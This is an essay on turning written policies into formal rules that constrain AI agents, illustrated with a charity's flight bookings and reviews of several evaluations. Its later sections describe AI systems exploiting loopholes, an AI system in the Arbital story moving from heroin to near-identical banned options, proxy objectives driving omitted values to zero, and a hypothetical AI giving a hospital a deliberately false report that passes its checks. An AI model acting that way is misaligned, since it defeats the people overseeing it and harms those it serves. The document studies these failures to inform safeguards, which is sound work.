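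Bouchekir and colleagues tested their whole system on 30 hidden tasks from a benchmark for in-car assistants, with three attempts at each. It succeeded on all three attempts for 16 tasks (53.3%), compared with 15 (50.0%) for the organisers' baseline. It succeeded on 66.7% of individual attempts, compared with 60.0% for the baseline. It also used more than four times as many tokens as the baseline and took 19.2 seconds per turn instead of 3.2.

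These figures don't isolate the quality of the translation, since they also depend on the assistant and 25 other checks. The results by category are more informative. The system did best on tasks where the assistant must avoid inventing things, because a program can check whether an identifier appeared in earlier data. It did worst on ambiguous requests. A program can check that the assistant asked a question and got a "yes", but it can't determine from the records whether the question was necessary.

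### Rules that compile and rules that are correct

A rule *compiles* if the software accepts its syntax and vocabulary. It is correct if its verdicts match what the original text requires. Compiling is much easier to measure, but it is weak evidence of correctness because "fare <= 6000" compiles just as well as "fare <= 600".

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) use a language model, the generator, to draft rules in Cedar from an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents. A "hard critic", an ordinary program, checks the rules' syntax and vocabulary, looks for rules that conflict or have no effect, and returns errors to the generator for up to three retries. A "soft critic", two calls to a smaller language model, assesses whether the rules match the meaning of the source documents.

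The hard critic can catch a rule that refers to a nonexistent tool, but not an extra zero in a fare limit. Only the soft critic checks meaning, and it relies on another model's judgment. Both models come from Google's Gemini family, so they may misread a sentence in the same way.

Mondl and colleagues tested the method with an 88-rule policy for agents that work with medical records. Researchers on an earlier project had created the policy with the help of a language model and coded 23 of its rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs and counted how many their Cedar rules would block. The agent tried to write to a record in 86 of the ordinary runs with the hand-coded rules active, and the Cedar rules blocked 85 of those runs.

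This shows that the new rules cover more than the hand-coded ones, which is what Mondl and colleagues claim. It doesn't show that the rules are correct, because the count isn't checked against independent judgments of which runs should have been blocked. A rule set that blocked every write would have scored 86 out of 86. Two rules, which require the agent to restate the patient's details and to get confirmation before writing, fired 416 times each in the replays, so a few broad requirements may account for much of the blocking.

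Some of the rules came from the earlier project's server code rather than the policy. Mondl and colleagues had a language model copy them to allow a fair comparison. Of the 29 prohibitions that fired, 14 came from this code. The researchers warn that developers may turn the protection off entirely if translated policies are too restrictive, so a high block rate could be a bad sign.

An agent running on GPT-5.5 translated 607 policies from software projects into ActPlane's restriction language. All of them compiled, and only two needed a second attempt. The work took 34 minutes and cost about 3 cents per policy, compared with an estimated $11 for a software engineer. But these 607 were the only policies, out of 1,361, that the researchers had classed as enforceable by the operating system. Two AI agents checked the translations and people reviewed 100 of them, but the account of this check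 includes no error rate.

A separate ActPlane test gives better evidence of correctness. A different model, Claude Opus 4.6, translated 38 of the policies without seeing the test cases. Each policy had five recorded work sessions, three that violated it and two that complied. The translated rules detected 77.2% of the 114 violations. The system also wrongly interfered in 18 of the 76 compliant sessions (23.7%), and 17 of these errors came from rules that were too broad. So a method that can compile every policy may still miss violations and disrupt legitimate work.

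These sessions were deliberately difficult, with some violations inside scripts and some compliant actions that closely resembled violations. When the translator was given the cases it had missed and revised its rules once, detection rose to 94.7%. That shows the rules are easy to repair, but the retest used the same cases, so it doesn't show how the revised rules would do on new ones. It also doesn't show whether the revisions caused more false alarms.

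VIGIL did better on its own test, catching 69 of 72 violations and raising 8 false alarms on 80 compliant runs. Li and colleagues labelled these 152 agent runs by hand, checking each run's record against the skill's documentation, so the result is stronger evidence than a compilation rate.

Li and colleagues excluded documentation that described only successful completion, user preferences or general standards of quality, and they discarded runs where the documentation was ambiguous. A rule such as "Staff should arrive fit to work" would probably have been excluded. The results suggest that language models can translate clear rules about observable actions quite well, but they are much weaker evidence of how well models translate vague wishes.

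### Clauses that the translator hands back

VIGIL lets its language model mark a clause as unsupported instead of writing a rule for it. A translator that has to write a rule for every clause will write one for "fit to work", even if the only available data is the length of the layover.

The model receives the policy text, the kinds of rule it may write, and a list of the actions, argument names and values that appeared in the agent's run. It may use only this vocabulary, and is told to write "Unsupported" for any clause it can't express that way. Ordinary software then checks every rule the model wrote and rejects any that use terms outside the list. VIGIL reports clauses that it can't connect to the run, so a person can see that nothing is enforcing them.

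An "unsupported" result would be more useful to the charity than the layover limit. The travel desk would know that it needed hotel and calendar data, or that someone had to review long trips. With the layover limit, the desk might assume the problem was solved.

The option to report a clause as unsupported only helps if the model recognises that it can't translate the clause. In the calendar example, the model produced a valid rule but left out "bulk", so there was nothing to report. Li and colleagues describe this as overgeneralisation rather than a failure to compile. Even when the model does report a clause, the clause remains unenforced until somebody acts on the report.

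Bouchekir and colleagues' compiler has a less visible fallback, which is to drop a required command and treat the rule as advice when it can't validate the command's arguments. This prevents the controller from requiring an impossible action, but it may also make a binding sentence in the policy optional. A deployer should at least receive a list of the affected rules.

### How much to formalise

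Lahiri describes a range of specifications for programs, from a few examples to a complete description:

| Kind of specification | What it contains | How software uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Single inputs with their expected outputs | Runs the program on those inputs |
| Code contracts | Conditions that must hold before, during or after execution | Checks them whenever the program runs |
| Logical contracts | Conditions that can refer to "all" or "some" of infinitely many things | Proves that they hold for every possible input |
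| Domain-specific languages | A complete description in a notation designed for one subject | Generates a correct program from it |

The charity's equivalent of a test is a verdict on a single itinerary, such as "reject the $420 trip". The travel desk can give a verdict in seconds and is unlikely to get it wrong, but the verdict settles only that case. The fare limit is more like a code contract, because the controller applies it to every suggestion. Moving along the range from single verdicts towards general rules extends the guarantee to more cases, but also commits the deployer to answers in cases it has never thought about.

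Lahiri recommends starting with tests where misunderstandings are likely, and writing fuller specifications where reliability matters more. Both approaches have some evidence behind them. In a collection of real bugs from large Java projects, conditions written by language models caught one bug in eight. A system called 3DGen went further, translating the prose of internet standards into complete formal descriptions of 20 network data formats, from which other software generated provably correct code. Much of this evidence comes from Lahiri's own research group, and most of it concerns benchmark problems. Network formats are also unusually suitable because their standards are meant to define every detail, and no such document exists for a charity's travel preferences.

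A program that meets its specification may still have no business acting. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, argue that a deployer must settle four things before delegating a task: what the request means, which evidence the agent may use, what method it may follow, and what authority it has. They illustrate this with the request "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting":

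| To settle | In the rebooking example |
|---|---|
| Meaning | Which traveller and trip, when the meeting starts, and when the traveller must arrive |
| Evidence | The current booking and travel policy, and airline availability less than 15 minutes old |
| Method | Check the policy, search for alternatives, hold a fare, and release it if nobody approves |
| Authority | Act alone only on a domestic trip in the same cabin that costs at most $200 more |

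Each row becomes a predicate on actions. Armesto and Kolb call the set of actions that satisfy all four the *delegation envelope*:

D = {a : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

where a is an action and σ, ε, π and ι stand for meaning, evidence, method and authority. Inside D the agent may act alone. At the boundary it must ask, and outside it must refer the decision to someone else or do nothing. An agent might find the perfect flight and still fall outside D because it relied on last year's travel policy.

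Their format can also record that something is unsettled. If the meeting time is missing, the specification includes an instruction to ask for it. The charity's sleep rule would need this instruction, because an agent that guessed the meeting time could protect the wrong night. Armesto and Kolb acknowledge that writing down the intent doesn't remove ambiguity, but it lets people inspect the ambiguity and decide what to do.

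This is a conceptual proposal with no experimental results. Armesto and Kolb predict that settling these points will help more than giving a model extra time to think, at least on tasks where much is unsettled, but they do not test this prediction. They also warn that too much specification can make a system unusable or shift the work to reviewers. A charity that books twenty flights a year could reasonably have a person review each one.

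### Why later checks miss a translation error

Once a translation is finished, the controller treats it as the deployer's intent. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) design a final check for high-risk actions such as bank transfers. The check starts from a "trusted intent object", a structured record of what the person asked for, and compares the exact proposed action with it. The action must also satisfy two levels of policy, with valid evidence for every condition. It can receive permission to execute only after the check produces a derivation of its decision that a separate program can verify.

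The permission can be used only once. In each of 100 trials, Wu and colleagues had 32 processes try to use the same permission simultaneously, and exactly one succeeded. But they say their check shows only that an action is consistent with the intent object, not that the object represents what the person meant.

The reason applies to every check that relies on a finished translation. Let i be the deployer's intent and T(i) the restrictions that the translator produces from it. A later check C computes its verdict from T(i), the suggestion s and the available facts f:

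verdict = C(T(i), s, f)

Suppose one charity wants a fare limit of $600 and another wants $6,000, but the first charity's translator types an extra zero. T(i) is then the same corpus for both charities, so C must give them the same verdict on any suggestion when the facts are the same. Making C more rigorous doesn't help, because nothing in its input shows which charity's limit is wrong.

Later checks can find errors that conflict with something else. If the corpus also limited the whole trip to $1,000, an analysis of the rules could show that the $6,000 fare limit never has any effect, and someone might investigate. But if the travel desk meant a layover limit of four hours and it was written as six, the checks could miss the error because six hours looks sensible and conflicts with nothing.

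Thorough checks could make a translation error harder to notice. If the agent proposed a $5,400 ticket, the controller would approve it with current evidence, a valid derivation and a record that it satisfied every restriction. Somebody would have to compare the corpus with a source independent of the translation, such as the finance committee's minutes or its members, to discover the extra zero.

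## Testing whether the restrictions match the intent

The most accessible thing to compare a translation with is the text it came from. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets out what a correct translation would have to achieve. The source text N and the formal policy P must reach the same decision in every state that the deployment can get into. With σ for the state and a for the action, the requirement is

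N(σ, a) = P(σ, a) for every reachable σ and every a.

The paper calls this *mutual entailment*. It resembles the policy gap that Choi and colleagues defined, but compares the policy with a text rather than with the organisation's needs. A policy that met it perfectly would reproduce every omission in the text.

Nobody can check this criterion directly, because P gives a definite answer in each case and N often doesn't. Suppose the charity's handbook says that the fare must be at most $600, and the agent proposes a trip with two tickets, $350 out and $380 back. A formal rule either accepts or rejects this trip, but whether the trip complies with the handbook is unclear until somebody decides if "the fare" means each ticket or the whole trip. A person or a language model can decide, but may be wrong, so any check that relies on that decision is only probably correct. The possible readings also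 multiply, so a text with ten phrases that each have two readings could correspond to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different policies.

The paper suggests three ways to relax the criterion, and describes each as an open research problem. Deployers could define terms beforehand, such as which data count as "sensitive". The charity can define "fare" with one line in a glossary, but "fit to work" would take much more. Deployers could also restrict the form of the text and the rules enough to make the comparison reliable. Or the translator could supply an upper limit on how far the text and the policy still diverge.

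### Can people check a restriction by reading it?

A deployer might instead ask someone to read the formal rules and judge whether they match its intent. Siu and colleagues tested how well people do this. They had found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that presented temporal logic as understandable to people, but none had tested the formulas on anyone except the authors.

They recruited 62 adults, mostly from a pool of volunteers at MIT, and also wrote to research groups in formal methods to find experts. The participants learned the rules of the capture-the-flag game and the notation, and answered practice questions with feedback. Each then judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. A case showed the starting positions on a grid and a specification that the blue team's plans had to satisfy. There were three possible answers:

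- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins the game.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan that satisfies it lets blue lose.

Participants earned $5, plus 67 cents for each correct answer, and the best scorer received another $25.

Blue only wanted to win, so participants didn't have to work out any unspoken wishes. They just had to decide whether the permitted set was empty and, if it wasn't, whether it contained a loophole.

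They answered 13.6 of the 30 cases correctly on average, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would score 33%, but always answering "valid" would score about 50%, because half of the 60 specifications were valid.

Participants were right more often than wrong on valid specifications, by 0.82 standard deviations, but wrong more often than right on specifications that allowed blue to lose, by 1.12 standard deviations. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, without checking whether every permitted plan would win. Anyone who reviews a controller's corpus this way is more likely to miss loopholes than other faults.

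Confidence was a poor predictor of accuracy. Participants were more confident when they were right, but only by 0.09 standard deviations. The 13 who knew formal methods well were highly confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28) and the experts' scores varied widely.

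Siu and colleagues presented the specifications as raw formulas, indented English text, or decision trees. People preferred the text, but no format led to significantly better answers. The text version replaced every symbol with words, so unfamiliar notation can't fully explain the wrong answers. Specification length, which ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, made no significant difference either.

The study has limits, and Siu and colleagues don't apply its figures to checking real robots. The task was new to all the participants, they had no experience of how often such specifications are valid, and the only penalty for a wrong answer was the missed payment. Experts in formal methods also rarely check specifications by hand. A restriction like fare(s) ≤ 600 is much simpler than any formula in the experiment, and a finance committee can probably read it correctly. The result is more worrying for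 rules about sequences of events, or for several rules that interact.

In a follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested active learning, a teaching method in which people work through problems themselves, both with and without feedback. Accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, which was higher than in the first study. The two groups that used active learning did not differ significantly from a group that didn't, so the method can't explain the improvement.

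More recent work has mostly used other measures. For *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated how well formal specifications captured what a program was meant to do, and they rated machine-written specifications about as highly as the reference ones. But these ratings measure how correct a specification looks, and the earlier participants were often confident in specifications that let their team lose. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) still treats checking by non-experts as a central difficulty and explores short explanations and timeline drawings as aids.

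People may do better at judging single cases. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which students and researchers who already knew temporal logic judged whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula. These participants scored higher, though they had only two answers to choose from, and some groups still found mismatches harder to recognise than matches. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool based on the same idea. A user writes a formula, looks at examples the tool generates from it, and revises the formula when an example is not what they meant. Users trained in logic also found the tool helpful.

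### Four mistakes to look for

Deployers can combine several partial tests, which are easiest to compare on the same mistakes. Suppose the handbook contains three clauses: the fare must be at most $600, departures must be no earlier than 06:00, and staff may not travel to a country under an official warning. A translator turns them into rules, with these results:

| What the charity wants | What the corpus tests | A trip it wrongly accepts |
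|---|---|---|
| All tickets together cost at most $600 | Each ticket costs at most $600 | $350 out and $380 back |
| Departure at 06:00 or later, local time | Departure at 06:00 or later, London time | A 02:00 flight from New York, when it is 07:00 in London |
| No travel to countries under a warning | Rejects a country if its warning field contains "yes", but the data source writes "active" | Any trip to a country under a warning |
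| Staff arrive fit to work | Nothing, because the handbook doesn't mention it | The $420 trip with the overnight layover |

### Labelled cases

The charity can run the corpus on trips it has already judged. If the controller's verdict differs from the charity's, either the rules contain a mistake or the charity has changed its mind.

Lahiri recommends testing a program's specification with two kinds of case. The specification should accept an input with its correct output and reject the same input with an altered output. The travel desk could likewise start with a good trip and spoil one detail at a time. Moving a New York departure to 02:00 would expose the error about clocks, and a single trip to a country under a warning would show that the warning rule never works.

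Automated checks of this kind showed that the specification for shared list elements was flawed because an empty list satisfies it. Over the whole evaluation, the checks found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones, all of which human labelling had missed.

*Spec-Harness* (2026) gives more reason for caution. It scores formal specifications of Java programs using tests and deliberately altered cases. Two senior PhD students, who didn't see the scores, rated 100 specifications that had already passed a program verifier. Their judgment of whether a specification was adequate matched the automated verdict for 67 of the 100.

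Choosing cases at random is inefficient. The charity disagreed with its original corpus on 50 of 1,000 itineraries, or 5%. If it had labelled 20 itineraries at random, the chance of finding no disagreement at all would have been

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

Bringing that chance down to 5% would have taken about 60 labelled itineraries. Cases close to a limit are more informative. If someone typed a four-hour layover limit as six hours, only a trip with a layover between four and six hours can reveal the mistake.

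Labelled cases can also reveal a wish that the handbook omits. The travel desk would reject the overnight layover, but the corpus would allow it. This works only if the desk judges trips by what the charity wants. If the desk looks up the answers in the handbook, it will label the layover acceptable and the test will miss the omission.

### Contradictory, redundant and vacuous rules

Some mistakes leave traces in the rules themselves, so a solver can search for them without any judgments from the deployer. Palumbo and colleagues recommend looking for contradictions and redundant rules before deployment, and asking under what conditions the corpus would block a sensitive action. For a corpus of restrictions, the main queries are:

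- **Contradiction:** does any suggestion satisfy all the restrictions? If none does, the controller will reject everything.
- **Redundancy:** does any suggestion violate this restriction while satisfying all the others? If none does, removing the restriction would change nothing.
- **Vacuity:** can the condition that triggers this restriction ever hold? If it can't, the restriction is *vacuous*, which means that every suggestion satisfies it automatically.

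The travel-warning rule is vacuous in practice because no country's field ever contains "yes". A solver can detect this only if its input specifies that the field is always either "none" or "active". Otherwise it will treat "yes" as a possible value and report that the rule can apply. The charity could also search its booking records for rules that have never rejected anything, though a correct rule against rare events may go years without rejecting a booking.

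None of these searches finds the fare and clock mistakes, because a per-ticket limit and a London clock are consistent with each other and with the rest of the corpus. Not every finding needs a repair, since a deployer may keep a redundant rule in case someone later removes the rule that makes it redundant.

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applies consistency checks and several other indirect tests to the requirements for dialysis machines. It calls them "useful but incomplete" because a formal version of a requirement can pass some of the tests and still miss part of the meaning. For example, one requirement is that the blood pump "stops and remains stopped". The method's logic describes only the current state, so it can require that the pump is stopped now but cannot directly express "remains", and a search for contradictions would not detect the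 omission.

### Coverage of the source text

Palumbo and colleagues check translated policies in two directions. *Coverage* means that each requirement in the source has at least one formal rule representing it. *Faithfulness* means that the source justifies each rule. If the translator had forgotten the clause about travel warnings, the coverage check should find the omission. If the translator had added a ban on budget airlines, the faithfulness check should find that no clause supports it.

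The charity's corpus would probably pass both checks even though all three rules are wrong, because each clause has a rule and each rule has a clause. Coverage shows only that somebody translated a clause, not that they translated it correctly. The coverage check also wouldn't flag the wish for rested staff as missing, because that wish isn't in the handbook.

The result also depends on how finely the checker divides the text into requirements. Suppose the handbook says "no departures before 06:00, except for medical evacuations". If the checker counts this as one requirement, a rule that omits the exception may appear to cover it.

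Palumbo and colleagues point out that a check may fail because the source is ambiguous, not because the translation is wrong. Their main experiments test the monitor rather than these checks, so they don't show how many translation errors the checks would catch.

### Translating the rules back

Another test is to have a language model describe a formal rule in ordinary language and compare the description with the original sentence. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) measures this for Monty, a tool that turns programmers' sentences into formal conditions on Java programs.

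Monty uses a language model to generate five candidate translations and discards any that don't compile. It tests the others on the program to see whether they crash and whether they are true of what the program does. A model then describes each candidate in English and compares the description with the original clause by clause, checking for missing or added clauses. Scores run from −1 for a contradiction to 1 for a perfect match. Monty averages eight scores for each candidate and drops those below 0.6.

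One example shows a fault that the comparison detected and another that it missed. A programmer writes that if an index (a position in a list) is valid, the inserted element will be at that index afterwards. A new element can also go just after the last one, but one candidate covered only positions before the end of the list. Its English description revealed this, and it scored 0.525. Another candidate crashed whenever the inserted element was empty. Its description read just like the original, so it scored a perfect 1, and only the tests on the program exposed the fault.

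The charity's clock mistake could go unnoticed in the same way. A model might describe the rule as "departures must be no earlier than 06:00", which matches the handbook word for word. Its description of the warning rule would probably also sound right. But "each ticket must cost at most $600" is visibly different from "the fare must be at most $600", so someone might ask which one the charity meant.

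Monty can decline to return a translation when no candidate scores well enough. Liu and colleagues compared its answers with the model's first attempt, counting a translation as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the reference:

| Language model | Sentences | First attempt correct | Returned by Monty and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 39, written by a person | 25 of 39 (64%) | 23 of 27 (85%) |
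| GPT-oss | 39, written by a person | 29 of 39 (74%) | 33 of 38 (87%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 96, written by a model | 85 of 96 (89%) | 87 of 91 (96%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96, written by a model | 87 of 96 (91%) | 88 of 95 (93%) |

With the weakest model, Monty cut wrong translations from 14 to 4, but it returned nothing for 12 sentences and found slightly fewer correct translations overall. With Claude Opus 4.8, it cut wrong translations only from 9 to 7. Even the sentences written by a person described existing formulas, so they are likely to be clearer than a charity's handbook.

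Comparing clauses is a weak test by itself. Given a randomly chosen correct candidate and a randomly chosen incorrect one, it scores the correct one higher about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Asking a model whether the formula matches the sentence achieves 62%. Much of Monty's gains therefore probably come from running the candidates on real code. A deployer doesn't have a finished program to test its restrictions on, but past bookings could serve a similar purpose.

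Monty did worst on 66 sentences that made false or misleading claims about the program. With Qwen2.5-Coder, it returned 22 translations, and only 5 were correct. Liu and colleagues think language models tend to write conditions that look true of the code, even when the sentence makes a different claim. A translator with the same tendency might turn a deployer's unusual policy into a more common one.

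### Asking about cases where two rules disagree

If the translator has produced two candidate rules, a program can look for a suggestion on which they give different verdicts and ask the deployer about it. Let x and y be the prices of the outward and return tickets. One candidate limits each ticket to $600, and the other limits their total. The solver looks for prices such that

x ≤ 600, y ≤ 600 and x + y > 600.

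It could return x = 600 and y = 1, which satisfies the conditions but would puzzle the finance committee. Restricting the search to fares the charity pays gives a more natural example, such as $350 and $380. The question for the committee is then "Should the agent book a trip that costs $350 out and $380 back?" If the committee answers no, the per-ticket limit is wrong.

Suppose a third candidate also counts baggage fees. A second question separates it from the limit on ticket prices alone:

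| Trip | Limit on each ticket | Limit on all tickets | Limit on tickets and bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| $350 out, $380 back, no bags | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| $280 out, $270 back, $60 for bags | Accept | Accept | Reject |

If the committee rejects the first trip and accepts the second, only the limit on all tickets fits. The committee might instead accept the first and reject the second, which fits none of the three candidates and would reveal a rule nobody has written down, perhaps a separate limit on baggage. In general, k yes-or-no questions can distinguish at most 2ᵏ candidates.

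These questions avoid much of what went wrong in the capture-the-flag experiment. The committee considers one trip instead of every trip that a rule permits, and doesn't need to read the rule. Approving whatever is on the screen doesn't help, since a "yes" eliminates a candidate just as a "no" does. Siu and colleagues similarly recommend having people choose the valid specification from several, because people tend to approve a specification when it is the only one shown. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) extends the method to temporal logic. The person only labels sequences of events and answers questions in ordinary language, and the program works out the formula.

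The best evidence from real people comes from TiCoder, the tool that asks programmers about inputs on which candidate programs differ. Lahiri reports that in a study of 15 professional developers, participants correctly judged 84% of AI-written code with TiCoder, up from 40% without it, and with less mental effort. But the study was small and used benchmark problems, and the developers were judging programs rather than restrictions.

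Monty also asks such questions, but Liu and colleagues tested them only with a simulated user who answered from the reference translation. Across two models, Monty had a question to ask and one correct candidate out of two in just 31 cases, and it chose a correct translation in 26 of them. A real finance committee could misread the question or give an answthat the travel desk disagrees with.

As with TiCoder, these questions can't reveal a mistake that all the candidates share. If one model writes three versions of the departure rule and all three use London time, they will give the same answer for the 02:00 flight from New York. The charity could have a second translator work from the handbook without seeing the first version. If that person uses local time, the two rules will give different answers for the flight, and someone will ask which time zone the charity meant.

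## How a suggestion can satisfy the restrictions and defeat the intent

A charity that tests its corpus carefully will still miss some loopholes. The trouble these cause depends on how the proposer chooses from the permitted set. In the travel example, a random choice would be a loophole 17% of the time (40 of 230), but a booking agent compares itineraries and offers the one that scores best, often the cheapest.

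### Choosing the cheapest of many

Suppose every loophole is cheaper than every sound itinerary. The proposer draws n itineraries at random from the permitted set, with repeats allowed, and offers the cheapest of them. It offers a sound itinerary only if all n draws are sound, and each draw is sound with probability 190/230. The chance that it offers a loophole is therefore

1 − (190/230)ⁿ.

The assumption about prices is extreme, so the table also includes two milder ones. In the third column, 20 of the loopholes are cheaper than every sound itinerary and the other 20 are more expensive. In the last column, price is unrelated to whether an itinerary is sound.

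| Itineraries compared | All loopholes cheaper | Half of the loopholes cheaper | Price unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 5 | 62% | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 85% | 60% | 17% |
| 20 | 98% | 84% | 17% |

The last column is the least realistic, because airlines usually have to discount trips that passengers dislike. If the charity wanted the fastest trip instead of the cheapest, searching would help, because it would rule out fourteen-hour layovers early. So search is a problem only when it tends to select suggestions that lack something the deployer wants but hasn't written down.

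Closing loopholes also helps less when the proposer compares more itineraries. If the charity closed 35 of the 40, a random choice would be a loophole only 2.6% of the time. But if the remaining five were still the cheapest itineraries, a proposer that picked the cheapest of about 74 permitted itineraries would again offer a loophole 85% of the time. One that compared every permitted itinerary would always offer a loophole, even if only one was left.

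A program that sorts a list by price would produce the same figures without knowing anything about tired travellers.

### Banning one loophole at a time

After a traveller complains about the $420 trip, the travel desk might ban layovers over 8 hours. The cheapest remaining trip could have two layovers of 7 hours 50 minutes. It satisfies the new restriction, but the traveller waits for 15 hours 40 minutes instead of 14. If the desk also limits total waiting time to 10 hours, the next suggestion could have a single layover from 22:00 to 05:50. That satisfies both limits but leaves the traveller in a terminal all night.

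*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, describes how, if designers add a penalty to exclude a search's best option, the next-best option may be whatever is most similar to it without triggering the penalty. In the article's example, programmers build an AI system to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage. When it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers penalise that. It moves on to cocaine, then to researching a drug that isn't on any list, then to paying humans to administer heroin.

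Each ban in the story seems to work until the system can consider more options. The same might happen to the charity even if its agent gets no smarter. If a contractor connects the agent to bus and ferry timetables, the agent can propose trips that nobody considered when writing the bans on layovers.

The argument makes three assumptions:

- The system searches for options that meet some criterion, such as a low price, so whatever made the banned option attractive also favours similar ones.
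- There are so many kinds of option that nobody can be sure of having described all the similar ones.
- Nobody can state exactly which options are good.

Arbital gives two games in which the argument fails. Tic-tac-toe has only nine squares, so someone who bans the centre can check that no other square has the same effect. Chess has far too many positions to check, but the rules define a win exactly, so a program that plays for a win doesn't need a growing list of bans. But if a poor chess program kept moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some reason, banning that could lead it to move the queen to the left edge instead.

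The charity's problem is more like tic-tac-toe than chess, because a thousand itineraries are few enough to check. The travel desk could review all 230 permitted ones in a few days, or ban loopholes one by one and finish after 40 bans. But timetables and fares change constantly, so by then the list would contain new itineraries. "Fit to work" is also much harder to define than a win at chess.

People sometimes behave this way too. When a government outlaws a profitable strategy, businesses that expect no penalty for obeying only the letter of the law often switch to one that barely complies. Arbital treats this as support for the argument but concedes that people obeying laws are a poor analogy for algorithms.

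A commenter on the article objected that nobody is likely to build a system that maximises a fixed goal minus a list of improvised penalties, because that design looks hopeless for many reasons. On this view, the argument counts against one bad design and doesn't reveal a general difficulty with AI. The reply was that advanced systems, including the kind the commenter preferred, will probably end up maximising something over a rich set of options.

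The objection offers little reassurance about controllers, because a proposer that looks for low prices under a list of prohibitions is close to the design the commenter dismissed. A better reason for optimism is that a modern proposer may consider more than price. A language model that has learned what travellers generally dislike might discard the overnight layover even if no restriction forbids it. This weakens the first assumption, but it relies on the proposer's judgment, which the controller was supposed to check.

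### Objectives that omit something

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a related result about objectives that include only some of what people care about. In their model, a state of the world has L attributes, and people want more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point, increasing one requires decreasing another. A designer gives an AI system a *proxy*, an objective that depends on fewer than L attributes. The system then changes the world step by step to increase the proxy as far as the resources allow.

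Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue a, quality of engagement q, diversity of content d, and the well-being of the community w. The total utility is a + q + d + w, and the limited resources are the users' attention and the space on the screen, represented by the constraint

a² + q² + d² + w² ≤ 100.

Well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly, so the designers put only a and q in the proxy. Suppose the system starts with a and q at 2 and d and w at 6, and that no attribute can fall below zero. It could then pass through these states:

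| State | a | q | d | w | Proxy (a + q) | Utility (all four) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. Utility rises too at first, which would encourage the designers to continue, but it ends below where it started.

One of the theorems explains the zeros in the bottom row. If the system settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. Otherwise the system could reduce a missing attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy counts, so it would not have reached its best state.

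The main theorem gives conditions under which this leads to disaster. It assumes that for every level of utility u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a *compact* set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under this assumption, optimising a proxy that omits something eventually drives utility to or below any given level, however low, if at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. This holds for every method of optimisation. Compactness is also necessary. Without it, there is some incomplete proxy that a system can push as far as possible while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

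The theorem applies only when the omitted attribute can fall low enough. In the table, diversity and well-being stop at zero, so utility never falls below 14.1. If utility had started at 12, the system would have left everyone better off despite the incomplete proxy. So the theorem doesn't imply that every omission is harmful, but omitting one attribute is enough to cause harm if that attribute can become very bad.

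In this model, restrictions set minimum values. For example, a rule that requires seven hours in a booked room stops a cost-cutting proposer from reducing rest time below seven hours. The corpus therefore protects the attributes it mentions, at least down to the limits it sets, but not the others. How much the charity could lose depends on which attributes the corpus omits. A tired traveller may waste a trip, but omitting the traveller's physical safety could lead to a much worse loss.

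The model also assumes all the attributes compete for resources. A wish that needs no resources, such as getting the ticket by email, may be satisfied even if nobody writes it down. The model further assumes the system keeps optimising for as long as it can, whereas the charity's agent chooses one trip from a list and stops. The harm disappears if the system improves the proxy while leaving every omitted attribute unchanged, but this is hard to enforce for attributes nobody has listed.

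An objective can also go wrong when the designer adds a reward to it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that earns a large reward M for reaching its goal and then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn more. Suppose the designer also gives it a reward of M/20 for being at a useful stepping stone. Collecting M/20 repeatedly gives a higher average reward than collecting M once in a long while, so the best policy under this objective is to stay at the stepping stone and never reach the goal.

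### A false report that agrees with the data

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) shows how checking suggestions against facts the deployer already knows can fail, using the example of a hospital's decision about a risky treatment. Suppose there are 100 patients, and the hospital knows from past data that the treatment helps 40 of them, but not which 40. A patient attribute, such as a pattern in their heartbeat, divides them into group A with 40 patients and group B with 60. The hospital asks an AI system how many patients in each group need the treatment, and will treat a group if the reported share is at least half.

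The hospital gains one point for each patient it treats correctly, loses one for each it treats wrongly, and gets nothing for leaving a patient untreated. In the worst case, the attribute is a perfect guide to who needs the treatment, and the AI system knows this but wants to do harm:

| | Group A (40 patients) | Group B (60 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need the treatment | 40 | 0 |
| Patients who need it, according to the AI system | 0 | 40 |
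| What the hospital does | Treats nobody | Treats everyone |

The report passes the check because it also puts the total number who need the treatment at 40. But the hospital treats 60 patients who don't need it and none of those who do, so it scores −60, or −3/5 per patient. An honest report would have led to a score of +40. Without the AI system, the hospital would have treated nobody and scored zero.

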